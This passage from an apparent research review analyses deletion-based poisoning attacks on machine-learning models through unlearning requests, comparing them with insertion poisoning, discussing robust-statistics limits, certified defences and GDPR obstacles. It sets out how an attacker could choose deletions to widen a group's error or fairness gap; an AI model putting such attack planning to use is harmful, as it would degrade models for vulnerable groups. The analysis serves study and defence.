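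Qian and colleagues' conclusion that the attack has minimal impact on accuracy is reasonable for Student Performance, but accuracy fell by about four to seven points in four of the other six cases. An operator who tracks accuracy would probably notice a fall of 5.9 points on a dataset as large as OULAD, so the penalty on training loss didn't reliably hide the attack.

### Whole records, altered records and transfer

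Some of the paper's experiments use "partial unlearning", which replaces records with slightly altered copies, so they aren't pure deletion attacks. A student might legitimately want to withdraw one sensitive detail, such as race, but the attacker chooses the alterations to widen the gap. The table separates the two kinds of request.

| What Qian and colleagues varied | Dataset | Request |
|---|---|---|
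| Unlearning method (including SISA) | Student Performance | Whole deletion |
| Transfer between unlearning methods | Student Performance | Whole deletion |
| Individual or group loss | xAPI-Edu-Data | Whole deletion |
| Sensitive attribute (poverty or disability) | OULAD | Altered records |
| Transfer between models | OULAD | Altered records |

The largest absolute gap probably comes from altered records. With logistic regression on OULAD and a 20% budget for alterations, the relative increase was about 2.0, which would raise the gap from 0.108 to about 0.32. Forget sets of altered records chosen on logistic regression also transferred to the two neural networks, with relative increases of 1.14 and 1.19. The attack also widened the gaps for poverty and disability, but those tests used altered records, so the evidence on whole deletions covers only gender.

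The accuracy figures for altered records must be wrong for at least one of two datasets, OULAD and xAPI-Edu-Data. At budgets of 5% and 25%, logistic regression and the network with one hidden layer each have the same accuracy and standard error on both datasets, which such different datasets can't plausibly produce.

The tests with SISA, an exact method, are the paper's best evidence that whole deletions can widen the gap through missing data. Qian and colleagues report that the attack also worked under SISA, and that forget sets transferred between SISA and the first-order and second-order updates. But both tests used the Student Performance dataset. With five shards, each model would learn from about 104 of the 519 training students, and retraining on so little data could change the gap by chance.

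### When ordinary requests widen the gap

Exact retraining can widen the gap even without an attacker if most deletion requests come from one group. In *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that ordinary requests are unevenly distributed. In one study, 44.4% of requests to news websites concerned crimes or professional wrongdoing. In another, wealthier and more educated people were more likely to want their data removed.

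De Min and colleagues simulated the extreme case, in which all the requests come from one group. They deleted a random half of that group and retrained a pretrained ResNet-18 without it, on three image datasets:

- In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model predicts whether someone is blond, and the deleted images show blond men.
- In Waterbirds, the model tells waterbirds from landbirds, and the deleted images show waterbirds on land.
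- In FairFace, the model predicts age, and the deleted images show Black people aged 20 to 29.

The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over three runs. Each cell shows the figure before deletion, after ordinary retraining, and after retraining with a correction that samples the group's remaining images more often.

| Dataset | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy on the group | Overall accuracy |
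|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 24.2 / 27.0 / 23.9 | 40.6 / 34.4 / 41.3 | 95.9 / 95.9 / 95.8 |
| Waterbirds | 26.2 / 30.4 / 28.3 | 56.6 / 49.4 / 51.6 | 87.7 / 86.5 / 87.2 |
| FairFace | 5.4 / 9.2 / 5.6 | 71.2 / 58.7 / 69.6 | 57.2 / 56.5 / 56.7 |

After ordinary retraining, the gap rose by similar amounts on all three datasets (2.8, 4.2 and 3.8 points), but the relative increases were 0.12, 0.16 and 0.70. FairFace had a much larger relative increase only because its starting gap was small, which is another reason to be cautious about the ratio of 2.1 on Student Performance.

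These results needed few deletions. Blond men make up about 0.8% of the CelebA training set, so deleting half of them removes 0.4% of the data. Accuracy on blond men fell by 6.2 points, while overall accuracy stayed at 95.9%. In Waterbirds, the group has 56 training images, so the request covered 28. Some of the change may be chance, because the averages come from three runs and the main comparison doesn't include a model retrained after deleting the same number of random images. But on CelebA, the drop in accuracy grew as more blond men were deleted, reaching about 20 points at 90%, which is hard to explain by chance.

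Large groups lost much less accuracy. When De Min and colleagues deleted 90% of the non-blond women, that group's share of the data fell from 44% to 7%, but its accuracy fell only slightly. Women appear in 94% of CelebA's blond images, so a model can do well by treating a man's face as a sign that the person isn't blond. Deleting blond men probably does more harm because it removes the examples that this shortcut gets wrong.

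The correction multiplies the chance of drawing each remaining image by the group's original size divided by its new size. If a group shrinks from 1,000 images to 500, the operator draws each remaining image twice as often. This restored accuracy almost completely on CelebA and FairFace. It worked less well on Waterbirds, probably because the network memorised the few remaining images. The operator also has to know everyone's group, which may mean storing sensitive attributes such as race.

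Approximate unlearning can add to the harm from missing data. On Waterbirds, the approximate method SalUn raised the equalized odds gap from 26.2 to 38.7 points. Retraining without the deleted data raised it by 4.2 points, so the other 8.3 came from the removal algorithm. On FairFace, the L1-sparse method left a gap of 6.1 points, compared with 9.2 after retraining. But its model still classified 74.1% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 57.8% for the retrained model, so the method had probably failed to remove much of what it was supposed to.

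*Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds a similar conflict when a pretrained vision model has to forget a whole group. Two methods cut accuracy on the forgotten group to zero but raised the demographic parity gap from 0.73 to 0.97 and 0.96. A third lowered the gap to 0.53 but left the model with 64.3% accuracy on that group. The method with the highest accuracy on the retained data also shifted the most bias onto other groups, so an operator has to check each group separately. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) builds a benchmark for this problem in language models that also take images, using deletion requests that come mostly or entirely from one group.

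*Fair Machine Unlearning* (Oesterling, Ma and colleagues, 2023) shows that most fast unlearning methods don't work with popular ways of correcting for unfairness during training, and proposes one that does. This may be because a penalty that compares people across groups, like the pairwise losses above, has no separate term for each person, so subtracting one person's gradient doesn't remove their effect on those comparisons.

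### Removing data to narrow the gap

Deletions can also make a model fairer. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, remove the training points that most harm performance on the groups where the model does worst, then retrain it. They measure success by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group, where each group combines a label with an attribute, such as "old women". Worst-group accuracy is closely related to equalized odds, because a gender's true-positive rate is the accuracy on its positive examples, and its false-positive rate is 1 minus the accuracy on its negative examples.

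The method first estimates $\tau(g)_i$, the effect of training point $i$ on the model's confidence in the right answer for group $g$. It then averages these effects over the groups, giving more weight to groups with a higher loss $\ell_g$:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}.$$

Suppose two groups have losses of 1.0 and 0.2, which give them weights of about 0.69 and 0.31. A training point that lowers the first group's score by 0.3 and raises the second's by 0.4 gets $A_i = -0.207 + 0.124 = -0.083$. Because $A_i$ is negative, the method removes the point, even though the point helps the second group more than it hurts the first.

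This raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6% on a version of CelebA in which the model predicts age. It took about 10,000 deletions from 50,000 images, whereas balancing the groups by random deletion would take 30,000. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.9% to 87.2%. A variant that inferred the groups itself reached 76.0% on the age task, so group labels aren't always necessary.

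Other work uses unlearning for the same purpose. *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2025) uses it to trace a model's unfair decisions back to the training data responsible. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies unlearning to vision models, for instance to weaken a link between gender and smiling.

An attacker could use Jain and colleagues' scores in reverse by requesting deletion of the points with the highest $A_i$, which help the worst-served groups most. In their experiments, the operator retrains the model, so the scores predict the effect of missing data rather than the side effects of an approximate update. Qian and colleagues' attack has much weaker evidence on this point.

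The harm may still be smaller than the benefit Jain and colleagues achieved. Many of the images in the most harmful categories had wrong labels, such as young people with platinum-blond hair labelled as grey-haired. Removing those images corrects the data, whereas an attacker has to remove correctly labelled examples, and the remaining data may make up for their loss. Small groups have the fewest similar examples to make up for deletions. In Waterbirds, deleting a random 28 of the smallest group's 56 images lowered its accuracy by 7.2 points, and an attacker could use the scores to pick the 28 that matter most.

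## Deleting data compared with inserting poisoned data

An attacker who wants a model to fail on a small group can delete the group's genuine examples, or insert mislabelled ones. A fair comparison gives both attackers the same budget of $k$ points. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, define the options for a training set of $n$ points:

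- Removal: the attacker deletes up to $k$ points.
- Addition: the attacker adds up to $k$ points with any content and any label.
- Replacement: the attacker swaps up to $k$ points for arbitrary new ones, so the training set stays the same size.

Removing data points is a deletion attack, adding them is an insertion attack, and replacing them combines the two. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) points out that deleting $k$ points and inserting $k$ new ones has the same effect as modifying $k$ points.

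### Five points against an average

Suppose a model is the average of 100 numbers, 50 zeros and 50 ones. An attacker who can delete or insert up to five numbers wants to push the average below 0.5.

| Attack | Calculation | New average |
|---|---|---|
| Delete five ones | 45/95 | 0.474 |
| Add five zeros | 50/105 | 0.476 |
| Replace five ones with zeros | 45/100 | 0.45 |
| Add five values of −100 | (50 − 500)/105 | −4.29 |

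Let $\mu$ be the original average, $a$ the average of the deleted points and $b$ the average of the inserted ones. The changes are

$$\text{deletion: } \frac{k}{n-k}(\mu - a), \qquad \text{insertion: } \frac{k}{n+k}(b-\mu).$$

For small $k$ the two fractions are almost equal, so the difference comes from $a$ and $b$. The attacker has to choose $a$ from the values already in the dataset, while $b$ can be any value the system accepts. If the system accepts only zeros and ones, deletion is slightly stronger in this example. If it accepts −100, inserting that value moves the average about 180 times as far as deletion does.

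The direction of the attack matters too, because deletion is better than insertion at erasing something rare but worse at making it more common. In a dataset of 95 zeros and five ones, deleting the ones lowers the average from 0.05 to 0, while adding five zeros lowers it only to 0.048. Adding five ones raises the average to 0.095, while deleting five zeros raises it only to 0.053.

The spread of the data limits what deletion can do. In any dataset with standard deviation $s$, deleting a share $\epsilon$ of the points moves the average by at most

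$$s\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}.$$

Deleting the ones from a dataset of five ones and 95 zeros reaches this limit exactly, since $0.218 \times 0.229 = 0.05$. Insertion has no such limit unless the system restricts the values it accepts.

### What a careful learner can withstand

Robust statistics is the study of how to estimate things from partly corrupted data. Write $P$ for the distribution of clean data and $Q$ for the distribution the learner sees. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* defines three kinds of contamination by a share $\epsilon$:

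- Additive: $Q = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon E$, where the attacker chooses the error distribution $E$.
- Subtractive: $Q$ is what remains of $P$ after the attacker censors a share $\epsilon$ of it, so $(1-\epsilon)Q \le P$ everywhere.
- General: $Q$ is within total variation distance $\epsilon$ of $P$, meaning that the two never differ by more than $\epsilon$ in the probability they give to any event.

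The chapter describes subtractive contamination (deleting data) as much easier to deal with in many settings. Inserting one point can move an average by any amount, but deleting one can move it far only if the data already contained an extreme outlier.

That argument applies to the plain average, but both attacks impose nearly the same limit on a learner with the best possible defense. Suppose a learner must determine whether a large population of pets is 52% cats and 48% dogs, or the reverse. For every 100 animals in the sample, an attacker can delete four of the more common kind, which leaves 48 of each. Adding four of the rarer kind gives 52 of each, and replacing two of the common kind with the rarer kind gives 50 of each. In every case the sample has equal numbers of cats and dogs, so the learner can't determine which population it came from.

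No learner can reliably distinguish two distributions whose total variation distance is at most $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ under additive contamination, $\epsilon$ under subtractive contamination or $2\epsilon$ under general contamination. In the additive case, $\epsilon$ is a share of the enlarged dataset, so adding $k$ points to $n$ gives $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon) = k/n$. Deleting $k$ of $n$ points also gives $k/n$. By this measure, deleting a point has the same effect as inserting one, and replacing a point has twice that effect.

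Definitions of the attacker's budget differ, so comparing deletion with insertion at the same nominal percentage can mislead. With 1,000 points and a nominal budget of 5%, the definitions in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) allow 50 removals but 52 additions. Under the definition of subtractive contamination in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), a nominal 5% budget lets the attacker censor at most 4.8% of the data. The 2026 paper also derives the exact worst-case distributions for choosing between two hypotheses, and finds that deletion is as amenable to this kind of analysis as the other two attacks.

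*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that, when attackers can delete data, suitably designed learners can solve the same tasks whether the attackers see the sample before choosing what to delete or know only the distribution. This is consistent with Cianfarani and Cohen's example, in which seeing the training data helped the attacker, because that example holds the learner fixed.

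### How deletion sets the limit for defences

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, connect the two attacks more closely. They call a dataset stable if deleting any share $\epsilon$ of its points leaves its average within a distance $\delta$ of the true mean in every direction and its variance close to 1. The smallest possible $\delta$ depends on how often extreme values occur. The table gives this value, leaving out constant factors, for data with a standard deviation of about 1 in each direction.

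| Clean data | Order of $\delta$ | With $\epsilon$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Tails no heavier than a bell curve's | $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ | 0.02 |
| Bounded fourth moment | $\epsilon^{3/4}$ | 0.03 |
| Bounded variance only | $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | 0.10 |

If the clean data are stable, an efficient algorithm can estimate the true mean to within a constant multiple of $\delta$, even after an attacker has replaced a share $\epsilon$ of the points with arbitrary values. A good enough defence therefore limits the harm an attacker can do by inserting data to roughly the harm they could do by deleting it. No defence can do much better. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* shows that if removing a share $2\epsilon$ of the clean distribution can move its mean by more than $\eta$, no method can guarantee an error below $\eta/2$ under general contamination.

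The defence detects inserted points by their combined effect. In bell-curve data with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and variance 1 in each, a typical point lies about 55 units from the centre. If an attacker makes 1% of the dataset lie at that distance, all in one direction, no single point looks unusual, but the average shifts by 0.55. The inserted points also raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 31, which makes them detectable. The algorithm finds the direction with too much variance, removes or down-weights extreme points along it, and repeats. Deleting the 1% of genuine points furthest along one direction shifts the average by only 0.027, but it lowers the variance slightly, to about 0.94, so a search for excess variance would miss it.

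These guarantees don't carry over directly to neural networks. They apply to estimating a mean, and for data with bell-curve tails they require on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ points in $d$ dimensions, where $\epsilon$ is the contaminated fraction. With 3,072 dimensions and 1% contamination, that is about 31 million points, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Ordinary training also doesn't include such a filter, so an attacker who inserts data keeps much of the advantage they have against a plain average.

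### When the attacker knows the target

Gao and colleagues study an attacker who knows which input the model will have to classify and changes the training data to make the model misclassify it. They prove that a learner with enough data can still reach any desired accuracy if the fraction of the training set the attacker can replace, $k/n$, shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. They extend this result to attackers who may both remove and add up to $k$ points, which includes attackers who only delete.

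One proof assumes the attacker can't predict the learner's random choices. The learner trains on a random sample of $\sqrt{n/k}$ points, where $n$ is the number of training points and $k$ is the number the attacker replaces. With a million training points and 100 replacements, the sample has 100 points, and the chance that it includes any replacement is at most 1%. Another proof covers attackers who know the random choices. In that proof, the learner splits the data into many parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote, much like the sharded models described earlier.

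The theorem has little practical use for training sets of ordinary size. Barash and colleagues allow a number of changes equal to the square root of the training set's size, which becomes a smaller share of the data as the set grows. For CIFAR-10 this allows 223 changes, so the defence would train on about 15 images. The voting version needs about 3,300 models, each also trained on roughly 15 images.

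An attacker who controls a fixed share of the data, however small, can sometimes make learning impossible. Gao and colleagues prove this for classifiers that separate points in three dimensions with a plane through the origin. If the training set is large enough, any learner that succeeds on clean data will get almost every targeted point wrong. Untargeted poisoning does much less harm, because some learner can keep its error proportional to $k/n$.

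The attacker in the impossibility proof flips the labels of the points around the target, and of those directly opposite, so that a plane that misclassifies the target fits the altered data perfectly. The correct plane now makes mistakes on the training set. Deletion can't cause such mistakes, because if all the labels are right, the correct classifier still fits every point that remains. A deletion attacker can only remove points that rule out wrong classifiers and rely on the learner to pick one of those classifiers. The proof as it stands therefore doesn't apply to deletion.

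The same difference appears in their experiment with $K$-nearest neighbours, which labels an input by a vote among the $K$ closest training points. Suppose eight of the ten points closest to a photograph are cats and two are dogs. Replacing three of the cats with dogs produces a tie. Inserting three dogs right next to the photograph does the same if they push three cats out of the closest ten. But when an attacker deletes a cat, the eleventh-closest point takes its place, and that is probably another cat, so the attacker has to keep deleting until enough of the closest ten are dogs.

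Gao and colleagues measured the budget needed to change each prediction on MNIST, with 60,000 training images. The budget grew almost in proportion to $K$ for replacement and addition, and was much larger for removal. The gap could be smaller on a dataset with fewer close substitutes than MNIST. In their neural network tests, they only added copies of the target image with the model's second-choice label, so those tests don't compare insertion with deletion.

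### One proof that covers both attacks

A single check can sometimes protect a prediction from both deletion and insertion. Suppose an operator suspects that someone has planted up to $k$ points in the training set $D$ but doesn't know which ones. The clean training set must then be $D$ with at most $k$ points missing:

$$\Delta_k(D) = \{D' \subseteq D : |D \setminus D'| \le k\}.$$

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents a method for trying to prove that a chosen input gets the same label under every training set in $\Delta_k(D)$, the collection of sets made by removing up to $k$ points from $D$. If the proof succeeds, up to $k$ planted points in $D$ can't have changed that label. A deletion attacker with a budget of $k$ could leave behind any of these same sets, so the proof also covers $k$ deletions from $D$ if the operator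 retrains with the same procedure.

A proof that a prediction stays the same when up to $k$ points are removed from the training set $D$ covers both past insertions and future deletions. If an operator proves this for $k = 64$, the model would give the same label if it had been trained without up to 64 planted points, or if it were retrained after 64 hostile deletions. The proof doesn't cover points added later, because the new training set would no longer be a subset of $D$.

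Drews and colleagues illustrate the method with 13 numbers, each labelled white or black. A decision tree, which classifies inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, splits them at 10. Seven of the nine numbers up to 10 are white, and the four larger ones are all black, so the tree labels the number 5 white. One could check whether deleting up to two points would change this label by training a tree on each of the 92 possible training sets. Their tool, Antidote, instead tracks the full set and the number of points that might be missing, then calculates the range of possible results. The split at 10 remains a best choice. Among the numbers up to 10, the white share is lowest, at 5/7, when two white points are deleted, so 5 is still labelled white.

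The reduction in work is much larger on real data. On a task of telling the digit 1 from 7, with 13,007 training images and decision trees two tests deep, Antidote proved that 38 of 100 test predictions would stay the same after the removal of any 64 images, about 0.5% of the data. Each proof took about 800 seconds on average and covered more than $10^{174}$ training sets. In another example, Antidote proved that removing any 192 images would not change a particular prediction.

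Antidote can fail to prove a prediction robust even when no attack exists, because its estimates can be too cautious. With simpler black-and-white images and trees three tests deep, a fast version proved 15 of 100 predictions robust to 64 removals, and a more precise version proved 52. Some predictions are fragile, though. On the Iris flower data, one branch of the smallest tree contained equal numbers of two species, so removing one flower could change the predicted label.

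The method relies on training that gives predictable results from the same data, so it suits decision trees better than neural networks trained with randomness. For neural networks, the vote-counting guarantee for sharded models also applies to deletions and insertions in the same way.

### What the experiments allow one to compare

Researchers have rarely studied deletion by itself. In 2021, Barash and colleagues knew of only one earlier attack that only omitted data, and it was limited to white-box attacks on binary classification. They also cite a 2019 attack that mixed deletions with other changes, but its paper doesn't examine the effect of the deletions.

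Barash and colleagues compare their attack with a poisoning benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020). Ranking deletion against insertion would require giving both attackers the same number of points, the same target images and wrong labels, and the same training afterwards. There are reasons to doubt that the comparison does this. The square-root rule would allow 50 deletions from the 2,500 CIFAR-10 images that Barash and colleagues trained on, so an insertion attack would need 50 points too. Barash and colleagues' looser definition of success, which accepts any wrong label, would also have to apply to both attacks.

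The poisoning attacks in the benchmark comparison may also not be pure insertion. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) notes that targeted poisoning attacks often add noise to existing training images, which makes them replacement attacks. It describes replacement as notably easier than addition because it also removes clean data. Replacement also gives a slightly higher share of poisoned points. In a training set of 2,500 images, 25 poisoned images make up 1% if they replace clean ones and 0.99% if they are added. The benchmark comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether deletion is stronger than pure insertion.

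*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) compares adding poisoned points to the training data with replacing clean points with poisoned ones, in attacks on overall accuracy. On MNIST with 3% poisoned data, replacement was slightly more powerful. The attacker picked the points to remove at random, though the paper suggests that an attacker would ideally remove the most important ones. Testing that would show how much chosen deletions add to an insertion attack.

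No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare deletion and insertion using equal budgets, the same targets and full retraining. The evidence for each attack therefore comes from separate experiments with different models and aims.

### Weakening groups by insertion

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) has some of the clearest results on harming a group by inserting data. The attacker can only add points. They don't know the model's parameters or its exact training data, but they have a separate sample from the same distribution. They find a subpopulation in that sample by shared attributes or by clustering in a network's internal representation. In the simplest version, they then insert examples from that subpopulation with wrong labels.

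On CIFAR-10, inserting 126 points caused a 74% error rate on one subpopulation, while accuracy on other images stayed about the same. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, 29 points increased one subpopulation's error by 50%. These are examples of what the attack can do, so the effect on a typical subpopulation may be smaller. Still, the damage is far greater than the drop of about seven points in De Min and colleagues' Waterbirds test, which deleted a random half of a small group. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, and chosen deletions might do more damage than random ones.

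Suppose a simple learner gives each group the most common label among that group's training points, and guesses between two labels if the group has no points. For a group with 20 correctly labelled points, an attacker who inserts data needs 21 mislabelled points to make every prediction wrong. An attacker who deletes data needs 20 requests to remove every point, but the learner then guesses and is right half the time. Insertion does more harm here because it teaches the model a wrong answer.

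Insertion also seems to require less knowledge of the training set, because a deletion attacker always has to name points that are in it. Jagielski and colleagues designed their insertion attack using a separate sample. When Cianfarani and Cohen used such a sample to choose deletions, the deletions were less effective than random ones, though their aim was different: to lower overall accuracy.

Insertion attacks can also target fairness. Jagielski and colleagues link their results to research on unequal treatment of minority groups, and cite attacks from the same period, by Solans and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues, on models designed to satisfy fairness constraints. Raising one demographic group's errors will often widen the equalized odds gap, but the 50% increase on UTKFace doesn't measure that gap, so it can't be compared directly with Qian and colleagues' results for deletion.

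Deleting examples from a small group can change its statistics more than inserting the same number, but the attacker can run out of examples to delete. Suppose the training data includes a group of 20 students, ten who passed and ten who failed. Deleting five passing students lowers the group's pass rate from 50% to 33%, while adding five failing students lowers it only to 40%. With ten students each, deletion lowers the rate to zero and insertion lowers it to 33%, but the deletion attacker then has no passing students left to remove. Similarly, an attacker who wants the pass rate to be near 100% can delete only the ten failing students, but can keep adding passing ones.

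### Stealth, timing and repair

Deletion leaves no bad points in the training set for a filter to find. Several defences against insertion try to find such points by looking for high loss, gradients pulled in an unusual direction, or suspicious clusters in the network's internal representation.

A filter that drops high-loss points might even add to the harm of a deletion attack. If an attacker deletes most of a small group, the model may fit the remaining members badly, and the filter could then remove them too. Diakonikolas and Kane accept that their method removes some genuine points, and guarantee only that it removes more bad points than good ones. That guarantee assumes the clean data is well behaved, which may not be true of a dataset with a few isolated members of a small group.

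Deletion's advantage in stealth is smaller if insertion attacks also get past the filters. Jagielski and colleagues tested four kinds of existing defence against their subpopulation attack and found that all had limitations. They also proved that models that predict from nearby examples, such as nearest neighbours, are inherently vulnerable to it. Deletion also leaves evidence outside the training data, because the operator receives a request for each point and can log what it removed and when. The log might show that the operator deleted half of a small group in a week, although ordinary requests can also cluster in one group.

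An attacker has to insert poisoned data before the operator trains or updates the model, but can request deletions after the model is in use. Deletion therefore lets the attacker study the model's behaviour first and target predictions that already look weak. An attacker can also combine the two methods by planting data and later requesting its deletion.

Repairing a model is easier after insertion than after deletion, provided the operator can identify the poisoned points. The operator can remove them and retrain on the remaining clean data, or use machine unlearning to avoid full retraining. After deletion, the operator may be able to learn from the log exactly what happened, but it can't restore the records if it has had to erase them. It has to find new examples that can replace them, and for a small group there may be very few.

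## What an attacker would need in practice

The experiments described so far simulate an operator who grants the requests, so they don't establish whether anyone has attacked a deployed system this way. For such an attack to work, five things have to be true of the same system:

1. The attacker can request the deletion of the harmful points.
2. The attacker can identify those points.
3. The operator removes their influence from the model, not only the records from storage.
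4. The removal reaches the deployed model before new data replaces what has gone.
5. Nobody notices the harm in time to repair it.

### Whose data an attacker can have deleted

The right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (European Union, 2016) covers only personal data about the person making the request, so an attacker can't use it to delete a stranger's record. Much of the evidence on deletion attacks comes from pictures of ships, frogs and handwritten digits, which would mostly fall outside this right because they aren't about anyone. Student records and photographs of faces are more likely to qualify, but under Article 11, an operator that can show it can't identify the person doesn't have to act unless that person supplies enough information to be identified.

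The requester also needs one of six grounds, such as that the operator no longer needs the data, or that the person has withdrawn consent and the operator has no other legal basis for using it. If the operator relies on its own legitimate interests instead of consent, the person can object, but the operator may keep the data if it has overriding grounds. There are also exceptions, such as for freedom of expression, legal duties to keep records, and legal claims. Another exception covers scientific research that erasure would seriously impair, so the damage an attacker hopes to cause to a research model might itself be a reason to refuse.

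Operators can also refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive" under Article 12(5), but they have to prove it. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the EU's highest court ruled that an operator can treat even a person's first request as excessive if it can show abusive intent. The case involved someone who asked to see their personal data and then claimed compensation. Article 12(5) also covers erasure, so an operator could use the same argument against a deletion attack, though the court didn't decide that point. The law firm HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive?* still describes Article 12(5) as a relatively high bar. It would be especially hard to clear if 100 people each made one ordinary-looking request.

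Operators grant many deletion requests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, published a survey of 764 organisations, *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Most organisations that received requests either rarely refused them or refused more than half. Authorities that investigated refusals found them justified overall, which suggests that an attacker's chances depend heavily on the kind of organisation that holds the data.

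A lone attacker's main problem is having too few records to choose from. Suppose changing one prediction requires deleting 40 particular records out of 50,000, and the attacker controls a random 500. On average, the attacker would hold 0.4 of the 40. An attacker who doesn't mind which prediction fails has better odds. In Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 experiment, 774 test images depended strongly on a single training image, so someone with a random 1% of the training images would hold the crucial training image for about eight of those test images.

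To get more records deleted, an attacker could open many accounts or recruit other people. The GDPR lets an operator with reasonable doubts about a requester's identity ask for more information to confirm it, which makes it harder to use many accounts. If the attacker created the data in those accounts, this would also no longer be a pure deletion attack. Recruiting people avoids both problems, but the attacker has to find the right people and persuade them. A single request can cover many training points if the person contributed a lot of data. The EDPB found that some organisations ask people which data they want erased, which would let a requester name particular records.

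### What an outsider can see

The strongest methods for choosing points assume far more access than a member of the public has.

| Who chooses the points | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Barash and colleagues' attacker | The entire training set, even in black-box attacks |
| Jasiorski and colleagues' attacker, for the worst-logits request | The training images and the model's scores on them |
| Cianfarani and Cohen's collective requesters | The full training set |
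| Anyone using Ilyas and Engstrom's influence method | The training set, the order of the batches and the model's state throughout training |
| An ordinary user of a deployed model | Their own records and the model's answers |

Without this access, an attacker may gain nothing by choosing which points to delete, as happened when Cianfarani and Cohen valued points using a separate sample. An outsider who can query the model may find a prediction that looks weak, but can't tell from the model's answers which training points support it.

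Some outsiders know more, because developers often train on public data and an attacker may have a copy of much of it. Forget sets chosen using one model can also work on another, although most of the evidence for this comes from approximate unlearning. Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also entitles people to a copy of their personal data. A group of people could each request a copy, pool the results and look for records that are unusual within the group. Access requests are common. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 1,633,986 worldwide in 2024, of which the company completed all but 534 at least in part. But the pooled data covers only the group, so its members can't tell whether someone else has a record that could replace theirs. The records they receive may also never have been used in training.

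Ma and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn about other people's data by colluding with other contributors, who would share what they supplied, or with the company that trained the model, which has all the data. They treat the attack's performance with full knowledge as an upper limit and consider partial or no knowledge more realistic. An insider with the full training set could also do damage more simply, such as by altering labels, though a deletion request would look more legitimate.

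An outsider could plausibly find some influential records among their own, particularly if they know they belong to a small group. They are much less likely to find the best set of records to delete for a chosen target without inside help.

### What operators actually remove

Erasing a record from storage doesn't change a trained model, and the law doesn't clearly require every operator to change the model too. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through queries, is insignificant. If running a model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation.

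This test is about extracting data from a model, whereas a deletion attack depends on the data's influence on the model's predictions. A student's record can help a model make correct predictions about similar students even if nobody can recover the record from the model. An operator could then argue that it only has to erase the stored record, which would leave the deployed model unchanged and cause the attack to fail.

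The EDPB lists possible safeguards for models that contain personal data. Operators can let people report that a model has memorised their data, then assess unlearning techniques in response. They can also train the model further to remove or suppress the data, or filter it out of the model's answers. These are examples for authorities to judge case by case, so a filter may not always be enough, and an attacker can't assume that a request will lead to unlearning.

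Authorities have stronger powers if an operator broke the law when it trained the model. They can order the operator to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or even the model. When deciding what is proportionate, they may consider whether retraining could fix the problem and whether a measure is technically and financially feasible. Losing the whole model would be worse for the operator than losing any chosen forget set, but an attacker can't cause this through the choice of records, because it depends on the operator's unlawful conduct.

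OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* says that people may be able to ask the company to stop certain information about them from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. In another document, OpenAI offers to remove personal data "from model outputs" and describes training its models to decline some requests for private information. An operator could meet a request about outputs with a filter that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The request would then cause no harm through missing data or an unlearning algorithm.

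Developers can also remove personal identifiers from the training data for future models, which OpenAI tries to do wherever possible. Removing a name and address from a text may protect the person, but the next model can still learn from the rest of the text. The same is true of a table of student records if the operator deletes the names and keeps the grades. The EDPB found that organisations commonly anonymise data instead of deleting it, and that some only mask it or replace the identifiers, which doesn't meet the legal standard. In either case, the training point is almost unchanged, so the attacker gains little or nothing.

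Deletion is most likely to affect a model when an organisation regularly retrains it on a current database, as a shop might do every week with a small recommendation model. Once a record is erased, the next training run won't include it, so an attacker can cause only the harm that comes from missing data. The attacker could cause the much larger damage seen with approximate unlearning methods only if the operator chose to use one.

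### Whether the removal arrives in time

The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay". Operators have a month to tell the requester what they have done, and can extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests. This deadline for replying doesn't by itself set a date for replacing a trained model. Half of the authorities in the EDPB's survey raised concerns about back-ups, and some organisations remove a person's data from a back-up only when a newer one overwrites it. If an operator trains its next model from an old copy of the data, that model will be trained on the deleted points too.

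New data can also arrive before the next training run. Suppose an attacker has $d$ similar records deleted, $r$ new records of the same kind arrive each month, and the operator retrains after $t$ months. The shortage at that point is

$$d - rt.$$

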